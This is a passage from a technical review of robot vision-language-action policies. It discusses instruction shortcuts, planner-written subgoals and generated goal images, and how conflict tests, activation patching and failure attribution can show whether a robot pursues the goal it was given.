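On average, this quantity equals I(a; ℓ | v), which is at most H(ℓ | v) in the data. With perfect probability estimates, it would give no reward in a scene with only one task, but it can still influence training because a network's estimates are imperfect. LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 55.2% to 66.5% on another simulated benchmark.

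*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested LangForce on altered LIBERO tasks. When the instruction in Spatial scenes named a new target, LangForce succeeded in 48% of attempts and π0.5 in 1%. When the objects were in new positions but the instruction stayed the same, LangForce did worse than π0.5, with 11% against 20% on Spatial and 4% against 38% on Goal. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relied too much on the words and too little on the image. An instruction shortcut would produce this pattern, but they didn't record where the arm went.

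APT first trains the part of the policy that produces movements using images alone, then adds language. In the tests reported by its creators, APT averaged 27% across both kinds of change, against 11% for π0.5. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite ranking for moved objects, where APT succeeded 18.8% of the time and the unmodified π0.5 succeeded 31.7% of the time. Until someone explains the difference, small gains on these benchmarks should be interpreted cautiously.

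### Demonstrations that require both the words and the scene

The information bound suggests a more basic remedy: collecting data in which neither the scene nor the instruction alone determines the action. Lian and colleagues regard ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution, but even one or two demonstrations can help. In four of Fang and colleagues' physical tasks, π0.5 followed the less familiar request in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of it, 8 with one and 22 with two. Adding CAG raised these numbers to 8, 20 and 30.

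Chen and colleagues target the instruction shortcut by training on pairs of demonstrations that share an instruction but require different movements. In simulation, they mirrored or shifted a scene, transformed the recorded movement to match, and kept the result if it still completed the task. Training on each pair together raised π0.5's success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a physical arm, with 400 demonstrations for each model, success at new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40. Adding more of the original data did not have a comparable effect. Even with all of it, success with swapped objects or new targets stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks.

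The paired scenes also have to look different to the robot. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. Neither the instruction nor the image now made clear where to go, and success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring the scenes from left to right, or shifting them as well, gave the policy a visible difference to learn from and restored its performance on those tasks.

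## Subgoals that one model writes for another

A robot policy that has mostly learned single movements can do little with a request like "get breakfast ready", so many systems divide the work. A *planner*, usually a large vision-language model, breaks the task into subgoals, and a lower policy carries them out one at a time. The lower policy gets its goal specification from another model instead of a person.

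*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark of 145 simulated tasks that each involve one to ten object placements, shows why designers have one model write subgoals for another. When lower-level policies received the whole instruction at once, they succeeded in 85.4% of attempts at tasks with one placement, 26.9% with two and none with five.

A planner can express its subgoals as sentences, pictures, target positions or codes that only another network can use. Sentences let people see what the robot is supposed to do next, but *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) points out that the system also has to learn to align those words with its actions.

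Training doesn't always require the lower policy to reach the subgoal it was given. According to *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025), the usual two-level setup with hindsight relabelling doesn't enforce this, so the planner may keep choosing subgoals that don't work. The paper proposes giving the planner credit only when the lower policy reaches the assigned subgoal.

### What changes in translation

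Suppose the planner's subgoal is "red mug beside the bowl", but the lower-level policy needs a picture, so an image generator draws the finished scene. The subgoal allows the mug on either side of the bowl, but the picture has to show details that the person laying breakfast didn't ask for: which side the mug is on, which way its handle points, its exact distance from the bowl and the pose of the robot's arm.

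The extra detail does no harm if she would accept the pictured scene and the robot can reproduce it. But if someone has since put a cereal box to the left of the bowl, the picture rules out using the right side instead, even though the sentence allows it. The generator may also draw a scene she would reject, such as one where the bowl has moved or the blue mug has disappeared.

Translating a picture into a sentence or a target point loses information. The description "a mug next to a bowl" omits the colour, and a target point for the mug omits its relation to the bowl. If a system turns a request to put the mug beside the bowl into a picture, then reduces the picture to a point, the lower policy receives the generator's arbitrary choice of the left side but not the requirement that the mug be beside the bowl.

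### Generated pictures of the finished scene

In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of image generator matters. They kept two trained policies, GR-MG and GHIL-Glue, unchanged and varied only the source of the goal image in tests on CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark.

| Source of the goal image | GR-MG, one step | GR-MG, five steps in a row | GHIL-Glue, one step |
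|---|---|---|---|
| True image of the finished scene | 73.6% | – | 39.0% |
| SGE-Goal (tuned FLUX.1 Kontext) | 73.1% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% | 13.2% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext without tuning | 50.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| No image, instruction only | 59.0% | 0.2% | – |

Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5 each came first on one of the study's two measures of editing quality, but a much smaller open model tuned to generate goal images produced more useful goals. The tuning method, SGE-Goal, marks where the object to be moved is now, predicts the area it will occupy afterwards, and then draws the finished scene using both areas. Training penalises changes outside those areas.

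The tuned model was trained on images from CALVIN, so familiarity could explain some of its lead. Chatterjee and colleagues also tuned models without the marked areas. This barely helped FLUX.1 Kontext, raising success from 50.3% to 50.7%. It raised FLUX.2 klein's success from 52.0% to 60.0%, and adding the marked areas raised it further to 71.8%. Familiarity therefore helps some models, but showing where the object should go helps more.

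Across nine generators, success correlated strongly with how well the pictures changed the right object and put it in the right place (rank correlations of about 0.9), but only weakly with photorealism (0.25 or less).

Each generated picture becomes the starting point for the next, so mistakes can accumulate. If every step succeeded independently at the one-step rate, GR-MG would complete five steps in a row about 10% of the time with Gemini's pictures (0.633⁵) and 21% with SGE-Goal's. The actual rates were 4.4% and 30.9%, which is consistent with errors building up in Gemini's pictures but not in SGE-Goal's.

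The ranking was different on SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator designed to predict results on physical robots. There, GHIL-Glue succeeded in 12.5% of attempts with Gemini's pictures and 10.4% with those of the better tuned model, a difference of only two successes in 96 attempts per generator.

GR-MG also receives the instruction in words. On single steps, it did better with the words alone than with both the words and pictures from the untuned FLUX.1 model, so poorly translating an instruction into pictures can be worse than not translating it.

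### True and generated subgoals with the same controller

Some planners produce subgoals that people can't read. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to LeWorldModel, which plans by the distance between image codes. The upper level chooses intermediate codes as subgoals, and the unchanged original model acts as the lower controller. The table gives success rates on Push-T for goals 50 steps away.

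| Subgoals given to the controller | Success |
|---|---|
| None, only the final goal | 52.7% |
| Generated by the upper level | 38.7% |
| Generated, with the search kept close to recorded movements | 48.7% |
| The same, with the list of subgoals fixed at the start | 64.0% |
| True future states from a recording | 73.3% |

The same controller succeeded in 73.3% of attempts with true subgoals and 38.7% with generated ones. Because the controller was the same, most of this gap of about 35 percentage points must come from the subgoals. The gap is approximate because the experiment with true subgoals had no matching figure for generated ones, so the 38.7% comes from the main benchmark, where it was the best of several settings. The true subgoals also came from a recording of an agent reaching the same goal, which no planner would have. Even with them, the controller failed in about a quarter of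 attempts, so better subgoals alone wouldn't solve the task.

The upper level searches for a few large steps whose predicted end point is close to the goal. In a test with two steps, Caselli and colleagues compared the predictions with the recorded states. When they gave the model the recorded movements, its error was 0.081 at the first subgoal and 0.216 at the second. With the movements chosen by the search, the error was 0.347 at the first and 0.011 at the second. The search had found movements that the model predicted would pass through an intermediate state far from the recorded one and end almost exactly at the goal.

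A different intermediate state may still be a good one, since there may be several routes to the goal. But when Caselli and colleagues converted the generated codes back into images, the images were blurred and didn't match positions the agent could reach. The controller also did worse with these subgoals than with none, probably because it tried to reach them.

Keeping the search close to movements from the training recordings made the subgoals more realistic. Fixing the whole list of subgoals at the start helped further at 50 steps, but not at 75, where success was 22.0% with a fixed list and 32.7% when the upper level kept replanning.

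### Assigning each lost subgoal to a cause

A recording of a known solution isn't always available, so *LADDER* uses a different method to separate planning failures from execution failures. At the end of each attempt, a program checks which subgoals are complete. For each incomplete one, it searches the log for a planner decision that ensured the subgoal would stay incomplete. The planner may never have named the subgoal, may have moved on too early and not come back, or may have repeated a command that the robot had already carried out until time ran out. If the program finds no such decision, it classifies the failure by what happened to the object, such as the gripper missing it, dropping it or putting it in the wrong place.

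Suppose the robot has to put the red mug and then a spoon beside the bowl. If the planner switches to the spoon while the mug is still at the back of the table, and never returns to the mug, the failure counts as a planner mistake. If the planner keeps giving the mug as the subgoal but the gripper keeps dropping it, the failure counts as an execution mistake.

Planners that didn't check results moved on too early for 33 to 43% of all subgoals, depending on how they timed the switch. When a vision-language model checked the camera image before each switch, the planner made mistakes of any kind on only 7% of subgoals, but the robots still failed to complete 53% of them. Even with correct subgoals from the simulator and perfect information about when each was complete, the lower policies finished only 29.6% of tasks. A system that used ready-made movement routines instead of a learned policy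 finished 40.1%, although it also received exact depth measurements from the simulator.

These figures point to execution as the main problem, but that category includes several kinds of failure. In the version with image checks, about 22% of subgoals never reached the lower policy because the system spent the time retrying earlier ones. These cases can't show whether the policy would have followed the subgoals. In one group of tasks, π0.5 put the object in the wrong place for nearly 5% of subgoals, even though the planner sent them one at a time. The log shows where the object ended up, but not whether π0.5 grounded the instruction wrongly or understood it and failed to carry it out.

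Counting subgoals one by one also misses failures that involve the relations between them. If the instruction is to put down the bowl first and then the mug, a robot that starts with the mug can complete both subgoals and still fail the task. The same is true if it has to clear away everything except the blue mug and clears away the blue mug too. Such cases made up 2.5% of all failed attempts in LADDER, but 32.3% of failed attempts in tasks that required a particular order. The benchmark's overall task score counts them as failures, but the subgoal analysis can't assign them to a cause because no subgoal was lost.

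### Target, change and completion criterion

A planner can reduce ambiguity by writing more than a short command. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE-Policy, in which a language model writes every subgoal in three parts. For the breakfast table, they might be:

- *Target:* the red mug.
- *Change:* the mug moves from the back of the table to beside the bowl.
- *Completion criterion:* the mug stands upright within 10 cm of the bowl, and the gripper has let go.

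The change specifies that the robot should move the mug, not the bowl. The criterion defines how close counts as "beside" and whether the mug may lie on its side. After each attempt, a separate component compares the scene with the criterion. If the subgoal isn't complete, the system writes a diagnosis and adds a recovery subgoal. If recovery keeps failing, the system revises the plan.

The format leaves other ambiguities open. The agent still has to identify which object "the red mug" refers to, and there may be two red mugs. The subgoal doesn't protect the blue mug unless the planner mentions it. The planner also chose the 10 cm figure, so the criterion states the planner's interpretation precisely but doesn't show that it matches the person's. If the planner wrongly took the request to mean any mug, a blue mug beside the bowl would pass the check.

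The right criterion also has to be something the robot can observe. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot told to wash a cup. Completing the washing movements doesn't show that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs a separate test. Even simple checks go wrong. When LADDER's image checker marked a placement as complete, it was right 88.6% of the time, but it detected only 61.8% of completed placements. Each one it missed led the planner to repeat a command the robot had already carried out.

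Checking a criterion after the lower policy acts doesn't change what that policy pursues. EMERGE-Policy uses existing policies, including π0.5, without further training. If π0.5 goes to the wrong object, the check may catch the mistake and trigger another attempt, but the policy still has the same tendencies.

On LIBERO-PRO tasks with implicit instructions, EMERGE-Policy succeeded in 77.8% of attempts, compared with 20.8% for π0.5 alone. But EMERGE-Policy also had five extra camera views for planning and more time per attempt. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't show how much each component contributed, so it isn't evidence that the three-part format caused the gain.

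### Success without following, and following without success

A lower policy usually observes the scene and often receives the original instruction, so it may be able to do the task without its subgoals. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, tested this with a system based on π0.5. Its planner writes a series of waypoints, each giving a target pose for the arm, a gripper state and a number of time steps. A second network uses each waypoint, along with the camera images and the instruction, to produce movements.

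The system succeeded in 91.0% of 500 attempts on LIBERO's Long suite. Xie and colleagues then replaced every target pose with the arm's current pose, so the plan no longer indicated where to go. Success stayed at 91.0%. The lower network could work out the movements from its other inputs, perhaps helped by a shortcut in the scene. It did respond to the planned number of time steps, so it ignored only part of the plan.

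In another version, they fed the waypoint into every layer of the lower network. The target pose then had a very large effect on the movements, but success fell to 15%. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where the difference between the current pose and the waypoint is roughly the sum of the movements the network has to produce. The network could therefore derive its movements from the waypoint without relying much on the images, and it couldn't correct its course when something went wrong. The second version followed its subgoals and the first ignored them, but someone who saw only the success rates would probably conclude the opposite.

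A third version limited the waypoint's influence and added noise to it during training, so the network also had to rely on the images. It succeeded in 96.2% of attempts. Erasing the target poses lowered this by 7.4 points, so the poses now made a difference, but the network still completed most of the tasks without them. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so another training run might give somewhat different figures.

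The same question arises when a single model writes a plan before acting. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chooses its actions. They compared a driving model before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The training often improved the predicted path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or didn't match the scene. A plan can also match an action without causing it, because the model may have derived both from the camera image.

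*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem, in which the plan is right but the action doesn't match it. For example, a robot whose plan was to pick up the soup grasped the cream cheese instead. On familiar tasks, the model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements. The proposed method generates several candidate movements, simulates the result of each and has a vision-language model choose the one that best fits the plan. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%. It can prevent the robot from grasping the cream cheese, but it doesn't show whether the policy had misread "soup", ignored it or missed the can.

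## What would show that an agent pursues the intended subgoal

A robot that puts the red mug beside the bowl every morning may do so because someone asked for it, or because it always does that at that table. The robot *pursues* the subgoal if it acts to bring about the subgoal as the person intended. The claim that it does so can be weak or strong, and evidence for a weak version often doesn't settle whether the stronger ones are true.

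### Four claims of increasing strength

1. *Sensitivity*: the agent's behaviour changes when the goal specification changes.
2. *Familiar success*: for each specification, the agent reaches the specified outcome in settings like those it trained in.
3. *Feature control*: when the intended feature and its substitutes call for different actions, the agent follows the intended feature.
4. *Coverage*: feature control holds over a stated range of scenes and training runs.

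Changing an agent's instructions can change its behavior without making it do what they ask. For example, when Chen and colleagues changed their request to π0.5, it did a different task from its demonstrations.

An agent's success in a familiar setting doesn't show which features its behavior depends on. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports tests of OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO's Goal suite. When the researchers replaced a task's instruction with one from another task, the policy did the newly requested task in 97% of attempts. But the objects were in their familiar places, so a policy that had memorized where to move for each instruction would score as well as one that looked for the objects.

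An agent can succeed without being sensitive to the goal it is given, as OpenVLA-OFT does in LIBERO's Object scenes. A test of success on familiar tasks therefore has to include scenes that allow more than one task.

Showing that a feature controls an agent's behaviour in one test doesn't show that the agent will pursue the intended subgoal in other cases. Until someone tried a mug of a third colour, the robot that learned to pour into a brown mug and not a pink one might have been following the rule "any mug that isn't pink". A result for one trained agent may also not hold for another. Among 512 maze agents, for example, one had an unusual preference.

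### What each test can support

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the specification in a fixed scene | Sensitivity, and familiar success if the agent does the new task | Whether the agent looks for the object or goes to its usual place |
| Remove the specification | The agent needs the specification | What the agent uses it for |
| Move the target | The agent follows the object, not its old place | Which feature of the object it follows |
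| Add a distractor that shares a feature with the target | The shared feature alone doesn't decide | Features that nobody thought to vary |
| Intervene inside the model | The specification affects action through a particular route | Whether the same route matters in other scenes |

Removing the specification is the easiest of these tests to misread. A policy that stops doing the designated task may still do another one, so the drop in success can overstate how much the policy depends on language. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) reports results for six trained models. Five of them did the designated task in 92 to 96% of episodes with its instruction and in 2.5 to 9% without one. When the input was empty, neutral or nonsensical, those five still completed some task in 30.5 to 94% of episodes. The instruction determined which task the robot did, but whether it did one at all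 depended on the scene. The sixth model, SmolVLA, completed almost nothing without an instruction, but its arm still moved to the stove in 99% of episodes.

For the same reason, a tester should record what the robot did as well as whether it succeeded. In the Goal suite, for example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded roughly 10% of the time without an instruction because it did a default task, which was occasionally the one being tested.

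Tests that move the target have a similar problem. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a robot had to put a named fruit on a plate. When the researchers changed the name, the robot reached for the original fruit in 10 of 10 episodes. When they swapped the fruit's position with a distractor's, it grasped the right fruit in 3 of 18. The score rose only when the robot grasped the named fruit, so a score that didn't rise could mean either that the robot reached for the wrong fruit or that it fumbled the right one.

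*Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) shows that success rates can fail to reveal whether an agent chose the intended object. It tested a policy on two tasks that differ only in the word that indicates which of two bowls to pick up. When the researchers replaced that word with a synonym missing from the training instructions, the synonym's meaning still influenced which bowl the policy chose, but often not whether it finished the task. Recording where the gripper first closes, as Zhang and colleagues did, measures the choice separately from the execution.

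To show that a distractor changes an agent's path, a test needs a matched control without the distractor. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square. In some grids, a key opened a door on the way. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. They also built grids with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs. That could reflect a preference for that side of the grid, so they ran the same grids without the key and found that the agent's paths were often different.

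You can't tell from the training data alone which distractors will matter. In another experiment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the researchers painted a coloured square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each task. The square identified the task perfectly, so the policy could have learned to rely on it instead of the instruction. But when the square and the instruction indicated different tasks, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. The researchers attribute this to the base model's existing ability to use instructions, which made the square unnecessary for learning the tasks.

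### Reversing the supplied direction

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the clearest tests of sensitivity. A trained encoder turns the robot's current position and the goal position into two vectors. The policy receives the direction and length of the step from the first vector to the second, along with the robot's full physical state. The encoder learns from the robot's own movements, so the direction can reflect the route around a wall.

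To test whether the policy uses the direction, they changed only the direction and kept the trained policy, the distance and the starting conditions the same. The simulated robot was in a U-shaped maze and could push forwards and turn, but not move sideways. They tested three trained policies on 42 pairs of start and goal positions with four initial headings, for 504 cases in total. The robot reached the goal in 45.8% of cases with the correct direction and 0.2% with the direction reversed, which corresponds to one success. Success also fell substantially when the direction was set to zero, at right angles to the correct one, or to one computed for a different goal.

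Only the direction changed, so it must have caused the drop. But the experiment doesn't establish feature control, because the goal was a position and no other feature competed with it. The maze contained no second object of the same colour and no familiar place where the goal used to be. The drop also shows only that the robot stopped reaching the original goal, and a robot disrupted by an unfamiliar input would score near zero too. When the robot receives the direction for a different goal, reaching that goal would be stronger evidence than failing to reach the first one.

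In a second task, the robot had to push a puck to a target. Reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, although the robot still touched the puck often. An agent can therefore often touch the right object without achieving the goal, and anyone using contact counts as a test needs to know how many contacts to expect by accident.

### A conflict test for the red mug

A *conflict test* is a trial in which two readings of the goal require different behaviour, although they required the same behaviour in training. Suppose that in training the red mug was the only mug and the only red object on the table, and it always stood at the back left. An agent would have earned the same reward whether it pursued "red mug", "any mug", "anything red" or "whatever is at the back left".

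To test which subgoal the agent pursues, a tester sets out a red mug, a blue mug, a red jar and two identical green glasses. One glass always stands at the back left. The other four objects rotate through four new positions, so that each is closest to the arm equally often. The tester asks for the red mug beside the bowl and records which object the gripper closes on first.

| Reading | Red mug | Blue mug | Red jar | Glass at the back left | Other glass |
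|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any mug | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything red | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Whatever is at the back left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| No preference | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

None of the four readings sends the arm to the other glass, so grasps of that glass measure how often the gripper lands on an object by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's invisible object served the same purpose in their mazes. Here are some invented counts for 200 trials:

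| | Red mug | Blue mug | Red jar | Glass at the back left | Other glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grasps | 148 | 30 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Minus the accidental baseline | 144 | 26 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The robot chose the red mug in 74% of trials, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68 to 80%. This result clearly fits the intended reading better than any of the others. The 30 grasps of the blue mug are far above the baseline, so the robot sometimes follows shape rather than colour. The six grasps of the jar are no evidence that it follows colour alone. The evidence that it favours the usual place is borderline, because if it had no preference between the two glasses, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time.

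The robot probably followed the request less often than its 148 correct grasps suggest. If it sometimes follows "any mug" and picks one of the two at random, its 30 grasps of the blue mug imply that about 30 of its grasps of the red mug were also random. That leaves about 118 trials in which it chose the red mug for both its colour and its shape.

These trials also can't rule out a robot that always goes to red mugs, whatever anyone asks for. The tester needs to repeat them in the same scenes, but ask for the blue mug or the jar. If the robot goes to the blue mug when asked for it, the request affects where it goes, and the robot can evidently tell the mugs apart and reach both.

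The other half of the subgoal, where the robot puts the mug, needs its own conflict. Suppose the tester also moves the bowl in every trial. Of the 148 red mugs the robot picks up, it puts 104 beside the bowl, 32 where the bowl used to be and 12 elsewhere. The success rate over all 200 trials is 52%, but that figure doesn't distinguish between picking the wrong object, which happens 52 times, and putting the right one in the bowl's old place, which happens 32 times.

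### What a run without failures can rule out

Now suppose that the robot chose the red mug in all 200 trials. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n. After 200 perfect trials, we can say with 95% confidence only that the robot fails less than about 1.5% of the time. A household that makes the request every morning could still see five failures a year. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 perfect trials.

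The same rule applies to runs in which a robot always fails. The fruit-picking robot ignored the new name in all 10 episodes, but it might still follow a changed name up to 26% of the time. (The approximation gives 30%, which is a little high because n is small.)

The rule covers only the kind of trial that the tester sampled. Two hundred trials with one robot in one kitchen are 200 samples of that robot's behavior there, but they cover only one training run and one kitchen. Swaminathan and colleagues' 504 cases came from three trained policies. Even if all three had responded to the direction in the same way, up to 63% of training runs could produce a policy that responds differently. So ten trials on each of 20 trained robots are usually better evidence of coverage than 200 trials on one.

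### Information that is present and information that is used

Even if a simple readout can recover "red mug" from a policy's internal activity, these trials are still needed to show whether the policy will pursue the mug. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, robots usually went to the old target even though the requested object could be read from the policy's internal activity. The readouts worked almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, so training hadn't erased the information.

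Arghal and colleagues found the same gap in their grid agent. A small network trained to read the agent's activations located the goal to within about two squares on average. To test whether this information affected the agent's moves, they used *activation patching*, which copies internal values from a run on one input into a run on another. Patching a single layer had no effect. The moves changed only when they patched all layers at once, at the parts of the input describing the grid or just before the move. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) instead deletes the activation direction that a readout relies on and checks whether the robot's behaviour changes.

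Patching can also work as a conflict test inside the model. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applied it to three VLAs (π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot). Suppose an apple is on the left, a banana is on the right and the request is for the apple. In a second run, the fruits have traded places and the request is for the banana. The arm goes left in both runs. The researchers copied some activations from the second run into the first and compared the result with two predictions:

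- If the activations carry *where to reach*, the arm still goes left.
- If they carry *which object to pick up*, the arm now goes right, because that is where the banana is in the first scene.

Copying the early-layer activations for the noun from one run into the other sent the arm to the banana. Copying the activations passed to the part of the network that produces movement had almost no effect, shifting the path by at most 2.2% of the way to the other object. But when the two runs called for different places, copying activations from three consecutive layers shifted the path by over 40% in one model and about 70% in the other two. The models seem to use the noun to select an object, work out where that object is and then pass the location to the arm.

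This is better evidence of pursuit than a readout, because the name sent the arm to the object's current position rather than a remembered one. It seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually returns to an object's old place. Training may explain the difference, since their π0.5 had learned from LIBERO, where each object had a fixed place. The evidence is also limited to 13 pairs of objects in two positions, at the first moment of each episode. It distinguishes going to an object from going to its remembered place, but an apple and a banana differ in both colour and shape, so it doesn't show which of the two the agent uses to identify the named object.

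Changing an instruction can show that it affects a policy's actions without showing that the policy understands it. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO and measured how the predicted actions changed. In GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with the name of an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. A policy that used the noun to find the object should react very differently to the two replacements. Wulff and Cangelosi note that they compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so they measured whether language influences the action, not whether the policy interprets it correctly.

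They also found that large effects on action can come with only small changes in the network's activity. Reversing words such as "left" had some of the strongest effects on GR00T's actions but barely changed the overall pattern of its activations. A tester who looked only for large internal differences would have missed this effect. The testing tools also need checking, because a faster approximation to patching agreed closely with patching itself in GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but not in π0.5 (0.09).

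### Does pursuit require an internal goal?

On one view, "pursues" describes what an agent does over a range of situations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese wherever we put it meets this definition, unlike one that wanders at random. The red-mug test works this way, since each reading gives a prediction that we can check against the counts.

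The behavioural view gives odd results when an agent's choices make no difference. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Wandering at random then gets the mouse there as well as any other behaviour would, so we can't tell from its behaviour whether it wants to reach the black hole.

An agent can also be more directed at its goal than its behaviour suggests. Arghal and colleagues decoded their agent's map of the grid from its activations and found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one. Many of the mistakes are therefore consistent with an agent heading for the goal with a faulty map.

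On the other view, an agent pursues a goal only if an internal representation of that goal causes its behaviour. A robot that stored the right movement for every camera image in the test would pass without pursuing anything in this sense. Behaviour alone may not reveal the difference. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes three ways to make a robot told to pick up a banana reach for an apple: changing which object it is looking for, where it sees that object, or where it moves its arm. The reach would look much the same each time, but only the first method changes anything like a goal.

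This view is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide which internal state counts as the goal, and there may not be a single one, as the failure of single-layer patching suggests. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that neither approach measures goal-directedness objectively, and that both measure only how well a chosen model fits the system.

For a robot's user, the two views differ mainly in what they imply about untested scenes. The robot with stored movements will fail at the first new image, while a robot that uses the words to find the mug has a good chance of succeeding. Evidence of an internal cause is therefore most useful as support for the claim that the robot will also behave as intended in scenes nobody has tested. It can't replace behavioural tests, because the only way to establish that a representation guides the arm is to change the representation and see what the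 arm does.

### Objections to conflict tests

Conflict tests put an agent in scenes unlike its training, so they may measure confusion rather than a goal. Some results look like confusion. When π0.5 received another task's instruction in LIBERO's Object scenes, it completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. But OpenVLA-OFT completed the usual task in at least 97% of trials of the same kind, which is hard to explain as confusion.

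A control can separate the two explanations by making the scene equally unfamiliar without putting the readings in conflict. For the breakfast table, the tester could leave the red mug in a new position and take away the blue mug, the jar and the glass at the back left. If the robot still misses the mug, the conflict isn't the cause. Arghal and colleagues ran checks of this sort on their grid agent by reflecting and rotating the grids and swapping the start with the goal. They found no significant change in performance.

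An agent can reasonably be tested less if the possible readings of its goal always agree where it will be used. If a household's only mug is red, nobody there needs to know whether the robot follows "red mug" or "any mug". But the robot's success then shows only that it works in that household with that mug, and the claim no longer holds when a guest brings a blue one. How much testing is worthwhile depends on how likely the readings are to lead to different actions and how bad the wrong outcome would be. Fetching the wrong medicine could be dangerous, so it justifies more testing than fetching the wrong mug, which is only a nuisance.

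The most general objection is that no finite set of tests can single out one goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that heads for cheese wants that particular piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or only to claim it. Adding another condition can split each answer again. The objection is correct, but a pursuit claim can be useful without identifying a unique goal. It can name the rival readings that the tests compared and the scenes in which they compared them, and leave other readings open. For example, 200 trials can support the claim that "the robot follows colour and shape over place, in these kitchens", and the household can use it to predict what the robot will do when the blue mug is closer.

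### How published claims compare with their tests

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, audited 105 papers on robots and other agents that use language. For each role a paper gave to language, such as specifying the task or organising the agent's skills, they recorded the kinds of evidence the paper reported.

| Evidence | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
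| Altering the language component and reporting the effect on behaviour | 97 | 92.4% |
| A matched comparison that rules out the main rival explanation | 85 | 81.0% |
| Checking the language content against the scene or its constraints | 76 | 72.4% |
| An observed outcome that led the agent to change a later attempt | 30 | 28.6% |

These shares are high for the first two kinds of evidence, but they don't show that 81% of papers establish feature control. The audit checks whether language made the claimed contribution, which is closer to sensitivity. A paper can meet the first standard by showing that success falls when the instruction is missing, without moving an object from its usual place. A paper also counts if it has the evidence for just one of its claims about language. Many of the papers don't claim that their agents learn from outcomes, so the low figure for feedback isn't a failure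 rate.

The audit describes four ways in which claims go beyond their tests, though it doesn't count how many claims do so. One is to treat task success as evidence that a system understood its instructions. In a robot system called CogACT, modifying only the part that produces movements substantially changed the success rate, so a better score needn't mean a better grasp of the instruction. Another is to treat a readable plan as a correct one. Statler, for example, keeps a written record of the scene, but may update it after attempting an action without checking that the action worked.

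One author did most of the coding, and about three quarters of the papers that entered screening came from the most cited tenth of a database search, so the percentages describe this collection and not the whole field. The entries for individual papers are more informative. In 15 papers, language served mainly to specify the task. Twelve of these reported a targeted test, and ten ruled out the main rival explanation. The original OpenVLA and GR00T N1 papers did neither, and the π0 paper reported a targeted test but did not rule out the main rival explanation. Other researchers later found that several policies, including π0 and later versions of OpenVLA and GR00T, headed for old targets or old places.
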